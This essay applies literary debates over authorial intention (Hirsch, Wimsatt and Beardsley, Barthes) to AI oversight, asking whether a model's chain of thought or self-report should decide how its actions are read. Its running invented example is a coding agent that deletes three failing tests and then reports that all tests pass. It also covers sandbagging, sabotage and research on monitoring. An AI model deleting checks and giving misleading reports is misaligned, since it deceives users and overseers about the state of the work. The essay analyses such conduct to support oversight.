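# Whether a model's stated intent should settle what its output means for oversight

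## The question and the terms it needs

AI oversight means reviewing what an AI model does, and blocking, investigating or correcting it where that seems necessary. An overseer is whoever does this work, either a person or a program acting for people. Much of the work is interpretation, because a model's output or action can often be read as either harmless or harmful. The model has usually written something about what it meant. Should the overseer let that account decide between the readings? Literary critics have argued since the 1940s over a similar question, whether an author's intention fixes the meaning of a text, and overseers can try out the critics' answers.

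In an invented example, a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, adds a feature to a program. Three of the program's tests, which check that the code still behaves as it should, now fail. The agent deletes all three, calling them obsolete in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions. It then runs the remaining tests and tells the user in a final summary that all tests pass.

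The three tests may have checked a function that the new feature replaced, in which case a careful programmer would have deleted them too. Or the new code may be broken, and the deletion removed the only sign of it. The overseer sees the same record in both cases.

### What an overseer can read

That record has several parts, which come into being at different moments and for different readers.

| What there is to read | In the example | When it appears | For whom |
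|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The summary reporting that all tests pass | At the end of the task | The user |
| Action | The command that deletes three tests | During the task | The computer that carries it out |
| Chain of thought | The remark that the tests are obsolete | Before the answer and between actions | No outside reader in particular; the model draws on it in producing what comes next |
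| Self-report | The agent's reply, if someone asks why it deleted the tests | On request, usually afterwards | Whoever asked |

A stated intent is anything a model says, in any of these places, about what it meant, believed or was trying to do. The word "obsolete" in the example is a stated intent because it gives the agent's professed reason for the deletion. The deletion is not a stated intent, though an overseer still has to interpret it.

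Outsiders seldom see a model's original chain of thought. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says a single problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) of reasoning. OpenAI withholds that raw text from customers but offers a summary on request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy. Its developer guide, *Thinking*, says that a different model writes the summary, that the model doing the reasoning never receives it, and that the newest models return no reasoning text by default. So a customer who reads that the agent considered the tests obsolete is reading a second model's paraphrase, though the developer's own staff can check the original.

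Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank the available material from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it: activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), raw reasoning, processed or summarized reasoning, and the explanation in a user's interface. Each step away can lose information. A summarizer may drop the hesitations and self-corrections that would help a reader judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the invented case, it might reduce "probably obsolete, though the user never mentioned them" to a statement that the agent found the tests obsolete. Li and colleagues' concern about summaries is reasonable, but they ran their own experiments on activations and raw reasoning, so they have not yet measured what summaries lose.

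Self-reports differ from the rest because the overseer helps produce them. Anthropic describes a technique for eliciting them in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems. Investigators cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and have the model answer. A general question about what was going on often drew a different answer from a pointed one about whether the model had reached the real internet. Similarly, an overseer who asks the coding agent "Why did you delete those tests?" may get a different account from one who asks "Were you hiding a bug?"

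### Three questions that run together

People who disagree about the deleted tests may be answering different questions. One is what the words mean. "All tests pass" is true of the tests that remain, but a user who doesn't know about the deletion will take it to cover the tests that existed when the work began, and on that understanding it is false. Another question is what the agent was trying to do, both in deleting the tests and in writing the summary. It might have been trying to tidy up old code, get to a clean result by the shortest route, or hide a fault. A third question is what the overseer should do, which might be to restore the files, reject the change, ask the user, look through the agent's other work, or do nothing.

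Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. An agent can write a misleading sentence without meaning to, and it can also mislead deliberately by saying something true. Even a well-meant deletion may be one the overseer should undo. Restoring three files takes little effort whichever explanation is right, but pulling the model out of service on the grounds that it deceives people seems to require some view about deception.

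*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates three kinds of thing that a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads a model's text for signs of trouble, may want to find out. The first is a property of the outcome, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The second is the process, meaning which steps the model took or which topics it reasoned about. The third is influence, meaning why the model gave its answer. The paper illustrates influence with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The wrong answers do no harm in themselves, and the only concern is the reason for them. The deleted tests are a mixed case, because a missing test can let a fault through regardless of why it was removed, but the reason still bears on what the agent may do later.

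### Intent and the statement of intent

The claim that intent should settle the matter in such cases sounds almost like the claim that stated intent should settle it. Under the first, the overseer should treat the deletion as housekeeping if the agent really was clearing away obsolete tests. Under the second, it is enough that the agent called the tests obsolete.

The second claim needs more support than the first. Laid out in full, it runs as follows:

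1. What the agent was trying to do settles how the overseer should take its conduct.
2. What the agent says about its aims is a reliable guide to what it was trying to do.
3. So what the agent says about its aims settles how the overseer should take its conduct.

The first premise is about the importance of intent, and the second is about evidence. The second has two conditions, which Anthropic states in discussing its methods. Reading a chain of thought and asking follow-up questions both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. A model could lie about a reason it partly understands, or it might sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with what it did. These failures are much the same for an overseer deciding whether to believe the word "obsolete", but they matter differently to someone deciding what is wrong with the agent.

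Because the premises are separate, people can accept one and reject the other. Someone who thinks intent is all-important but that a model's word is poor evidence of it will look for other evidence, for instance by resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point in the record, often with the text edited, to see whether its behaviour changes. Someone who thinks intent is irrelevant may still read every chain of thought carefully, because a line such as "delete these before anyone notices" is a good reason to investigate under any theory of meaning. The reliability premise can also be true in some cases and false in others. A chain of thought might be reliable where a later self-report is not, or the reverse, and the same model might report its arithmetic accurately but not its shortcuts.

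The difference matters in practice, since Anthropic first accepted and later withdrew an explanation based on what its models had said they believed.

### The quarrel over authors

Grüttemeier (2022), *Intention and Interpretation*, a history of the subject from antiquity onwards, begins with a dispute over a poem on a university wall. Eugen Gomringer's *avenidas*, published in 1953, arranges six Spanish words into a pattern of avenues, flowers, women and, at the end, an admirer. A Berlin university that had awarded Gomringer a prize painted the poem on its façade with his permission. In 2016 the students' committee asked for its removal, arguing that it repeated a tradition of treating women as muses for male artists and called to mind the harassment women face every day. Gomringer answered that he had intended no such message. The university replaced the poem. The dispute raises all three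 of the overseer's questions, which are what the poem means, what Gomringer intended, and what a university should have on its wall. Grüttemeier claims that critics would not have accepted a reading like the students', which went against an author's known and sincere intention, until about the middle of the twentieth century, after W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had attacked the appeal to intention in a 1946 essay.

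Critics have looked to the author, the text and the reader to settle what a text means. *Why Literature Professors Turned Against Authors* (Farrell, 2019) traces how professional critics moved from the author to the text and then, at least in their slogans, to the reader. Roland Barthes announced the death of the author and the birth of the reader in 1967. The semiotician Umberto Eco gave the three candidates Latin names. *Intentio auctoris* is what the author wanted to say, *intentio operis* is what the text says through its own coherence and the system of language behind it, and *intentio lectoris* is what readers find in it through their own expectations and wishes. Intentionalism is the view that what the author actually intended fixes, or helps to fix, what a text means; E. D. Hirsch defended it at length against Wimsatt and Beardsley. Anti-intentionalism is the view that meaning does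 not depend on what the author intended, so its supporters must choose between the text and the audience. For the coding agent, the text is the summary together with the rest of the record, and the audience is the user who relies on it or the overseer who checks it. The author would seem to be the model, but this is open to dispute because a company trained it and a user gave it the task.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

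Researchers can run a model again with one line changed, a test unavailable to a critic who doubts a poet's account of a poem. They have developed two measures of how far a model's written reasoning deserves trust.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what actually produced its output. Nobody can yet read the whole of that production off the network, so Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure it through behaviour. They show a second model a question and the first model's answer to it, and ask it to predict how the first model will answer a similar question. It predicts once without the first model's chain of thought and once with it. If the stated reasons are the real ones, they should help. The score is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

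score = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A predictor whose accuracy rises from 60% to 76% gains 16 of the 40 percentage points it could have gained, so its score is 0.4.

One of the tasks Lewis-Lim and colleagues used was to predict from patients' records whether they had diabetes. A small open model, Olmo3-7B-Think, named blood glucose as its deciding factor, and its answers were consistent with this. It answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. The researchers then trained the model to keep its reasoning to a set length. In one of the resulting versions, the reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but the model answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, mostly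 because the model had become less consistent, which even a candid explanation could not have fixed. A low score is therefore not by itself a sign of concealment.

Li and colleagues set a stricter standard than good predictions alone. They count a reasoning step as faithful only if the network's activations encode the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output.

Monitorability concerns the reader of the model's reasoning. Bürger and colleagues, following earlier work, define it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Lewis-Lim and colleagues test it by adding a sentence to a multiple-choice medical question, for example one saying that most of the model's colleagues favour option A when A is wrong. Suppose the model then switches to A, and the monitor sees only the chain of thought. The monitor can tell that the added sentence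 caused the switch if the reasoning mentions the colleagues, but it has little evidence of this if the reasoning makes a purely clinical case for A.

A monitor may also misread a text that contains the information it needs. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade analyses of possible security flaws in code, given the code, the reasoning, the final answers and a reference answer. The jury chose the right grade for 42% of one model's analyses, while grading every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the study's own human grades much more closely than the jury did. Monitorability therefore always depends on both the text and the reader, and a different overseer may get more or less out of the same chain of thought.

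In the case of the deleted tests, "obsolete" is a faithful reason if the agent deleted them because it judged them out of date. An overseer could check this by rerunning the agent with tests that are just as outdated but happen to pass. If the agent tends to leave those alone, the original tests' failing probably influenced the deletion more than their age did. Monitorability depends on which property the overseer wants to detect. The chain of thought may show clearly that the agent deleted tests, which makes it useful for catching deletions, while giving a false reason for them.

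Both measures come from many runs, but the overseer usually has only one. Bürger and colleagues state that experiments like theirs, which add or remove a piece of information and count how the answers shift, cannot establish whether that information influenced any individual response. They make claims only about a model's chains of thought as a group. A good score would give the overseer some reason to believe the description "obsolete", but it could not show that these three tests were obsolete.

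## The case for letting the author's intention decide

Intentionalists hold that what an author meant settles what a text means, and some argue that without the author, no reading could be right or wrong. Their examples are mostly poems, but their arguments apply to any use of language, including an agent's report that all tests pass. If they are right, their arguments support the first premise of the argument about stated intent, which is that what the agent was trying to do settles how an overseer should interpret its conduct.

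### Hirsch's standard for a correct reading

E. D. Hirsch, an American literary scholar, published *Validity in Interpretation* in 1967 in answer to critics who treated a poem as complete in itself and the poet's intentions as irrelevant. *The formalist roots of Stanley Fish's and E.D. Hirsch's hermeneutics* (Stopel, 2013) sets out his argument. Marks on paper mean nothing unless somebody means something by them or takes them to mean something, so any meaning a critic finds in a text must be either the author's or a reader's. A critic who sets the author aside therefore puts a reader in the author's place. But being a reader doesn't give one person's meaning priority over another's. Without the author's meaning to appeal to, critics could describe what they found in a text but couldn't say that another critic had got it wrong. Hirsch concluded that the author's meaning is "the only compelling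 normative principle that could lend validity to an interpretation".

In *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), Hirsch grants that nothing in a text forces a reader to look for the author's meaning, and he regards the choice of what to look for as an ethical one. He claims only that people who want interpretation to produce knowledge have no other practical standard. An overseer does want knowledge, because if two reviewers disagree about which tests "all tests pass" covers, one may approve a change that the other rejects.

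Hirsch argues that the ordinary rules of English can never fix a meaning on their own, because more than one convention can govern the same words. Programmers often report on the tests they have just run, and the agent's summary is true if read that way. But it is false if read like a contractor's report, which is expected to cover everything the client handed over. Hirsch's conclusion seems too strong, because the circumstances often show which convention applies. Still, the words and the setting will sometimes allow two readings, and the author's intention is then an obvious way to choose between them.

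Hirsch uses Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" as an example. Its speaker remembers a girl who seemed beyond the reach of time, then describes her dead and carried round by the turning earth with the rocks and trees. Cleanth Brooks found horror at her lifelessness in the ending, while F. W. Bateson found consolation in her becoming part of nature. Hirsch preferred Bateson's reading because Wordsworth, at that time, tended to think of nature as alive. *On Authorial Intention* (Nagao, 1991) points out that Hirsch later conceded fuller evidence might reverse this verdict or leave the matter undecided. It also describes his method, in which an interpreter guesses at the meaning of the whole, then tests the guess against rival guesses and against the parts of the text that depend on it least. On this view, a single correct reading exists, but nobody can be certain of having found it.

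Hirsch explained why old texts seem to change their meaning by separating meaning from significance. Meaning is what the author meant by the words, and it stays the same. Significance is the relation between that meaning and something else, such as a later reader, another period or a set of values, and it changes when the other thing does. Grüttemeier asks whether the Berlin students had found part of the meaning of *avenidas* or only its significance. If they had found only its significance, Gomringer could be right about the poem and the university could still be right to take it down.

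The same division helps an overseer. Suppose the agent honestly believed the tests were leftovers, and deleting them then let a fault reach thousands of customers. That harm is part of the deletion's significance, so the overseer can cite it as a reason to restore the files without accusing the agent of anything.

But the division may be too simple. Stopel cites an objection by the philosopher George Wilson, who imagines someone reading "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; Socrates is mortal". The reader understands each sentence and knows that each is an assertion, but doesn't see that the third is supposed to follow from the other two. The connection they missed is neither the meaning of a sentence nor its significance for a later age. An overseer could make a similar mistake with the agent's record, by understanding the deletion, the test run and the summary separately without noticing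 that the deletion made the test run succeed.

### The poem on the beach

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels thought Hirsch had conceded too much in treating the author's meaning as a standard that readers choose. In "Against Theory" (1982), they argued that a text's meaning simply is its author's intended meaning, so there is nothing to choose. They support this mainly with a story about someone walking on a beach who finds marks in the sand that spell out a stanza of "A slumber did my spirit seal". A wave washes up and, as it draws back, leaves the second stanza below the first. Either some agent made the marks, perhaps a spirit of the sea, or they are an extraordinary accident. Knapp and Michaels claim that once the walker decides it was an accident, the marks "will merely seem to resemble words" (quoted in Hobbs, *Against Confusion*, 1988).

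In the recent essay *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, Michaels argues that the story shows that anyone who sees the marks as an English poem already takes them to be the work of someone who knew English and had the idea of a line of verse. A reader does not first work out what the marks mean and then ask whether anyone meant it. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Michaels treats an intention as part of the description of what someone is doing, which one can ask about with "Why are you saying that?" He rejects the view that an intention is a private event in the author's head that precedes and causes the words.

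If Knapp and Michaels are right, the agent's summary is language only if somebody meant something by it, so an overseer would first have to know whether a model can mean anything. Hobbs, who studied language from the standpoint of AI, gives reasons to doubt them. His intuition about the beach is the opposite of theirs, but he thinks neither intuition is worth much, because each depends on a theory the person already holds. His everyday examples are more persuasive. A newspaper once reported that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft was carrying a "plague" to show where its journey began. The writer meant "plaque", and the sentence is funny because it means something nobody intended. In another example, someone enters 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator, which displays 169.88. The designers almost certainly never considered that calculation, and few people would credit the calculator with intentions,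 yet the user can copy the answer onto a tax return and become legally responsible for it.

An intentionalist might reply that the designers meant the calculator to display the answer to any sum a user entered, including this one. That is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the misprint. Hobbs's examples count against the claim that nothing is language unless somebody meant it, but not against the more modest claim that when somebody did mean something, a reader who misses it has misunderstood them. The program that runs the agent's tests is much like the calculator, and an overseer can rely on its count of passes without asking about its intentions. But the agent chose which tests to run, so the overseer has reason to ask about the agent's aims.

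### Which intentions count

An agent may have several intentions at once, and some may have no bearing on what its summary means. Fernflores (2010), in *Beyond the Intentional Fallacy*, follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in arguing that critics should ask which of an author's intentions matter, instead of whether any do. Paul Grice and Quentin Skinner each gave a useful answer to that question.

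Grice, a philosopher of language, defined speaker meaning in the article "Meaning" (1957). A speaker means something by an utterance if three conditions hold:

1. The speaker intends the utterance to produce a response in a hearer, typically a belief.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognize that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for responding.

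Grice illustrates the third condition with a man who learns that someone has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph would convince him even if he found it by accident, but a drawing would give him a reason to believe this only if he realized that somebody had made it to tell him something. So the person who makes the drawing means something by it in Grice's sense, while the person who shows the photograph need not.

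The agent's deletion works like the photograph. With the three failing tests gone, the test program reports no failures, and whoever reads the result may draw the wrong conclusion without thinking about the agent. The summary works like the drawing, because the user believes it only as something the agent is telling them. If the agent also planned to hide a fault, that plan is not part of what it meant by the summary, since the plan would fail if the user recognized it. Speaker meaning therefore leaves out the intention an overseer may most want to discover. Grice's definition also fits a chain of thought poorly, since a chain of thought has no particular outside reader. Michaels avoids this difficulty by allowing that people can mean something when they talk to themselves.

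In "Motives, Intentions and the Interpretation of Texts" (1972), Skinner, a historian of political thought, distinguished motives for writing from intentions in writing. A motive, such as a need for money, comes before the work and could have led to a different work. An intention in writing is what the author was doing in the work, such as attacking an opponent or ridiculing a policy. Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters* (1702) calls for harsh measures against Protestants outside the Church of England, but Defoe was one of these Dissenters and was parodying the people who wanted such measures. A reader has to recognize the parody to understand the pamphlet, but doesn't have to know whether Defoe needed money.

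The agent might intend its summary to report a result, or to reassure the user so that nobody looks further. Its motive might be a tendency, picked up in training, to finish every task with a clean result. Under Skinner's distinction between intention and motive, a reader can interpret the summary without knowing the motive. An overseer deciding what to do about the agent will still want to know the motive, because it could also affect the next task.

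### The Humpty Dumpty problem

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument" and tells Alice that his words mean whatever he chooses. Hirsch treats the exchange as the classic text in the dispute over whether convention or intention determines what words mean. Most people think Humpty Dumpty is wrong, but he seems to be right if an author's intention alone determines meaning.

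*Extreme actual intentionalism* holds that a text means whatever its author intended, even if the words do not ordinarily mean that. *Texts Without Authors*, a paper on literature written by AI, gives the example of an author who writes "the apple is red" and intends it to mean that the banana is yellow, which on this view is what the sentence means. *Modest actual intentionalism*, which the philosophers Noël Carroll and Robert Stecker have defended in different versions, holds that the author's intention fixes the meaning only if the words can have that meaning under the ordinary rules of the language. If they cannot, some modest intentionalists hold that the passage means nothing. Others hold that it keeps its conventional meaning, or stays ambiguous if convention leaves it so.

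Suppose the agent writes "all tests pass" in two situations. In the first, it has run the remaining tests and means that those pass. In the second, it has run no tests and means only that the code looks sound.

| View | Meaning if the agent meant "the remaining tests pass" | Meaning if the agent meant "the code looks sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | The remaining tests pass | The code looks sound |
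| Modest, without a fallback | The remaining tests pass | None |
| Modest, with convention as the fallback | The remaining tests pass | The tests ran and passed, which is false |

Hirsch was closer to the modest view than many of his critics supposed. His definition of verbal meaning in *Validity in Interpretation* requires both that the author willed the meaning and that the words can convey it to others. In *Objective Interpretation*, Hirsch (1960) had already excluded an author's private associations and counted only what other people could understand under the norms of the language, even if it took them hard work. Michaels comes closer to Humpty Dumpty's view. Wittgenstein had asked whether anyone could say "bububu" and mean "If it doesn't rain I shall go for a walk", expecting the answer no. Michaels thinks a member of a Wittgenstein reading group could easily do so, even when alone,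 as long as it made sense to the speaker.

The modest view is much safer for an overseer. Under the extreme view, an agent that had run no tests could still have told the truth if it had a suitable meaning in mind, and the overseer could not call any report false without first finding out what the agent meant. The modest view with a fallback lets the overseer hold the agent to its words. But in the first situation, the summary is true under all three views, even though the user still doesn't know that three tests are gone. Even a correct account of what the sentence means can leave open whether the agent was honest.

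### Why an author's word is only evidence

Intentionalists argue about what the author meant, which is different from what the author says he or she meant. Hirsch accepted that nobody can enter an author's mind. Fernflores explains that Hirsch wrote of "validation" instead of "verification" because verifying an interpretation would mean showing that it is true, while validating it means showing that it is probably true on present evidence. New evidence can overturn a validated interpretation. An author's remarks are part of the evidence, but Nagao stresses that for Hirsch, quoting a letter or a conversation isn't enough. The interpreter has to reconstruct the whole outlook from which the author wrote.

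Nagao's best example comes from W. K. Wimsatt, one of the two critics who had attacked the appeal to intention. The editor Frank Harris had praised A. E. Housman's poem "1887" for mocking snobbish patriotism, and Housman angrily denied that it did. Wimsatt gave the denial little weight because Housman made it afterwards and under provocation, and relied instead on the details of the poem and the sceptical tone of Housman's other work. He presented this as a case for leaving intention out of interpretation, but Nagao argues that he had merely preferred good evidence of Housman's intention to bad. If an overseer asks the coding agent "Were you hiding a bug?", the answer will also come afterwards and in response to an accusation. How the agent handles failing tests in its other tasks may be a better guide to its intention, as Housman's other poems were to his.

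A sincere author can also be wrong about what they intended. Michaels, who thinks a text means only what its author meant, says that authors' statements of their intentions are "not necessarily dispositive". People who believe they were only trying to amuse can come to see that they were also trying to hurt. Their later account describes the same intention more accurately.

An explanation also needs interpreting. Fernflores discusses an example from the philosophers George Dickie and W. Kent Wilson. Antoine sees a fly in Brennan's soup and, by a slip of the tongue, warns him that there is a "filé" (a thickener) in it. Brennan is irritated because he already knows that, and Antoine explains that he meant an insect. Dickie and Wilson argue that if Brennan needs to know Antoine's intention to understand the first remark, he must also know the intention behind the explanation, and so on without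 end. Fernflores replies that their own account, on which hearers infer intentions from evidence, faces the same regress. In practice Brennan can stop the regress by looking in the bowl. If the overseer asks what "obsolete" meant and the agent answers that the tests "no longer applied", the overseer has another sentence to interpret and would do better to open the deleted tests.

Even readers who treat an author's intention as supreme may decline to follow the author's latest statement. Grüttemeier retells a Talmudic story in which rabbis disagree over whether an oven is ritually pure. A voice from heaven supports Rabbi Eliezer, but the others reject it because scripture tells them to follow the majority. Many commentators before the 1960s held that God, as the law's author, had wanted the majority to decide, so the rabbis were following his intention when they ignored the voice. Some modern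 scholars read the story as a rejection of authorial intention, but Grüttemeier found no commentator before the 1960s who praised the rabbis for overruling God.

Intentionalism therefore does not support the further step of explaining a model's conduct by what the model said it believed. Anthropic took that step for a time in July 2026.

### What the reason for the deletion changes

The best argument for caring about intent in oversight is that the overseer should respond differently depending on whether the deletion was a mistake, a shortcut or sabotage. This argument has little to do with the meaning of sentences.

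If it was a mistake, the agent wrongly thought the new feature had replaced the function the tests checked. The overseer can restore the tests and give the agent better information about what they cover. If it was a shortcut, the agent wanted a clean result and the tests were preventing one. Better information won't help much, because an agent that has learned to get rid of failures may next rewrite the tests so they always pass. The overseer should stop the agent from editing tests at all, look for the same habit in its other work, and ask whether its training rewarded clean results however it obtained them. If it was sabotage, the agent wanted the fault to stay in the program. The overseer has to withdraw its access and recheck everything it has touched, including work that looks good, since the agent may have made it look good on purpose.

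An overseer who treats sabotage as a mistake gives a saboteur access to the files again. One who makes the opposite error loses a useful agent and spends days searching for damage that isn't there. The missing files look the same in all three cases. The overseer therefore has a practical reason to care about intent, even if the anti-intentionalists are right about poems. If models turned out to have no intentions in the ordinary sense, the overseer would still need a way to tell these patterns of behaviour apart.

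The word "obsolete" does not help much in telling a mistake from a shortcut or sabotage. A mistaken agent would write it sincerely, an agent taking a shortcut might write it as an excuse, and a saboteur would write it to mislead the reviewer. Hirsch's method of testing rival guesses suggests looking for facts that are more likely under one explanation than another. The overseer can check whether the agent read the tests before deleting them, whether it searched for other code that still used the function, and whether it tried to repair the failures first. If it never opened the test files and deleted them seconds after they failed, it is hard to believe that it honestly judged them out of date. To tell a shortcut from sabotage, the overseer would still need to know whether the agent had any sign that the new code was broken.

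## The case for judging the text without its author

Anti-intentionalists think a reader can judge a text without first settling what its author meant. If they are right, an overseer can judge the agent's summary and the deletion without deciding whether to believe the word "obsolete". The best-known argument for their view comes from Wimsatt and Beardsley, who objected to critics explaining poems by the poet's life.

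### Neither available nor desirable

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1954, first published in 1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley claim that an author's intention, meaning the plan in the author's mind, is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. They accept that a poem comes from its author's plan, but deny that this makes the plan the standard for judging the poem.

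Their argument about availability is a dilemma. If the poet carried out the plan, the poem shows what the plan was, and the critic needs nothing else. If the poet failed, the plan isn't in the poem, and a critic who finds it in a letter has learned about something the poet didn't manage to write. According to Grüttemeier (2022), in *Intentional fallacy and its slipstream*, Wimsatt later explained that by "available" he meant that there could be no better evidence than the poem itself, not that papers might be lost.

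This dilemma doesn't apply well to deception. A poet's success may show in the poem, but when an agent succeeds in hiding a fault, the record doesn't show its plan to hide it.

The argument about desirability holds up better. Wimsatt and Beardsley compare a poem to a pudding or a machine, which people judge by whether it works. The critic Ananda Coomaraswamy thought artistic criticism should ask whether artists achieved their intentions. Wimsatt and Beardsley reply that, by that standard, a skilful murder is as successful as a skilful poem, because both went according to plan. Likewise, an agent that set out to hide a fault and hid it has achieved its intention, but no overseer would approve the work for that reason.

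Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that a poem is separate from its author once written and belongs to the public, because it consists of public language. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, likens this view to that of the judges of William Prynne, whom an English court punished in the 1630s for a book attacking the theatre. The comparison shows that authors can suffer for meanings they deny. Grüttemeier objects instead that the argument is circular, because defining criticism as looking only at the work already makes the author's plans irrelevant. That seems a fair criticism of a theory of poetry, but an overseer has an independent reason to look at the code itself, because the user will run it.

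The 1946 essay referred only to a work's "success", so a reader could agree that good intentions don't make a good poem and still think they fix what the poem means. In 1968 Wimsatt wrote that the claim should have covered "either the meaning or the value" of a work. But he also conceded that an author is likely to be a good, though not infallible, guide. If a poet says there is red in the poem, critics will look carefully and expect to find it. Grüttemeier considers this a retreat, since the 1946 essay had rejected the poet as an authority outside the poem. The later position is more useful to an overseer, who can treat the word "obsolete" as a reason to look at the test files but not as proof that they are obsolete.

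### The letter to Eliot

Near the end of T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", the speaker says he has heard mermaids singing to each other. John Donne wrote "Teach me to heare Mermaides singing" three centuries earlier. Was Eliot alluding to Donne?

Wimsatt and Beardsley describe two ways to find out whether the mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock" allude to John Donne. A critic can write to Eliot, who was still alive, and ask him, or can consider whether the allusion would make sense in the poem. By the second method, an allusion to Andrew Marvell is easier to support. Prufrock speaks of squeezing the universe into a ball, and the phrase gets much of its sadness from the passionate lines by Marvell that it echoes. The case for Donne is weaker. He treats hearing mermaids as a marvel, on a par with getting a mandrake root pregnant, whereas Prufrock's mermaids seem to stand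 for romance, so the resemblance may not matter.

Wimsatt and Beardsley think that Eliot's answer about whether he had Donne in mind, even if clear and irrefutable, would be a fact about Eliot and have nothing to do with the poem. If the line gains from the connection to Donne, a reader can show this without Eliot's help. Otherwise, any connection was only in his mind. They write that "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle", though a letter from him may settle a bet.

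Cleanth Brooks, a critic of the same school, wrote to Eliot in 1937 to ask what he thought of Brooks's account of *The Waste Land*, and Eliot approved of it. Brooks evidently valued Eliot's opinion, but according to Grüttemeier he decided against printing Eliot's letter because he didn't want to use the author's approval to support his interpretation. He did mention the letter in a 1993 interview.

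"The Intentional Fallacy" argues that writing to T. S. Eliot to ask whether a line in "Prufrock" alludes to Donne would not settle what the poem means. Similarly, an agent's answer to "Why did you delete those tests?" might be true and interesting, but it cannot change which tests the summary covers or whether the code works.

### Where a chain of thought belongs

Wimsatt and Beardsley sort the evidence for a poem's meaning into three kinds. Each has a counterpart in the case of the deleted tests.

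| Evidence | For a poem | For the deleted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Its words, read with the help of grammar, dictionaries and the wider culture | The summary, the commands and the test files, read as programmers ordinarily read them |
| External | Letters, journals or conversations about how or why the poet wrote it | The agent's answer when someone asks about the deletion |
| Intermediate | Private or half-private meanings that the author, or the author's circle, attached to words | The way this agent has used "obsolete" in other tasks |

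Internal evidence is public, since anyone who knows the language can check it. Critics should rely on it, use intermediate evidence in moderation and leave external evidence to biographers. Wimsatt and Beardsley admit that the boundaries between these kinds aren't sharp, but they give an example of how to rank them. Donne wrote that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". The scholar Charles Coffin, who knew how much the new astronomy interested Donne, took this to mean the earth's motion round the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley think it means an earthquake. Donne says that people reckon afterwards what the movement "did and meant", which fits an earthquake that has ended better than an orbit that never stops.

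A chain of thought is harder to classify as internal or external. One reason to call it internal is that the model produced it in the same run as the rest of its output and drew on it for what came next. Wimsatt and Beardsley considered a similar question about the notes Eliot published with *The Waste Land*. They argue that critics should judge the notes like any other part of the composition, even though the notes look like an outside guide to his intention. By that reasoning, the word "obsolete" is as much a part of the agent's work as the summary is.

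The chain of thought is a comment on how and why the agent did something, which is how Wimsatt and Beardsley define external evidence. Like a poet's workbook, it feeds into the finished work without being part of it, and the user may never see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics* points out that their scheme doesn't classify workbooks, diaries and drafts well, because these seem to belong to all three kinds of evidence at once.

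Beardsley's later definition is more helpful. In *Aesthetics* (1958) he called evidence internal if it comes from inspecting the object itself, so what counts as internal depends on which object the overseer is judging. An overseer asking whether the summary misled the user is judging only the summary, so the chain of thought is external evidence. It becomes internal when the overseer asks how the agent behaved during the task, because the object is then the whole record. Even then, the word "obsolete" in the chain of thought has no special authority. Like one of Eliot's notes, it is more text to examine, and the overseer can compare it with the test files.

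The chain of thought can also supply evidence of how the agent uses a word. Suppose the agent had called tests obsolete in fifty earlier tasks, always when they failed and never when they passed. For this agent, "obsolete" would mean little more than "failing". An overseer could learn that from the pattern without asking the agent.

### Barthes's different reasons

Roland Barthes also wanted to remove the author, but for almost the opposite purpose. He begins *The Death of the Author* (1967) with a sentence from Balzac's "Sarrasine" about the whims and fears of a castrato disguised as a woman, and asks who is speaking. It might be the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author with his literary ideas about women, or popular wisdom. Barthes thinks nobody can ever know, because writing destroys every voice and origin. He adds that, in linguistic terms, the author is only whoever says "I".

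Wimsatt and Beardsley rejected the author's intention as a standard so that critics could correct each other using public evidence. In a companion essay, "The Affective Fallacy", they also rejected readers' emotional responses. Barthes wanted to free readers from the idea of a single correct meaning. His view would be a poor basis for oversight, because an overseer who accepted it could never call a summary false.

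Barthes also limits his claim in a way that excludes much of what agents do. He writes that the author disappears when someone recounts an action "no longer in order to act directly upon reality". A command that deletes three files acts directly on reality. Matějková and Ircing, in *The Author was Killed by an AI* (2024), think language models closely resemble Barthes's "scriptor", who replaces the author and only mixes existing texts. But they argue that this scriptor still needs a human author, partly because somebody has to be responsible for what the text does.

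### Practical messages and public conventions

The 1946 argument may not apply to the agent at all, because Wimsatt and Beardsley exempt "practical messages", and "All tests pass" is one. They say such messages succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention behind them.

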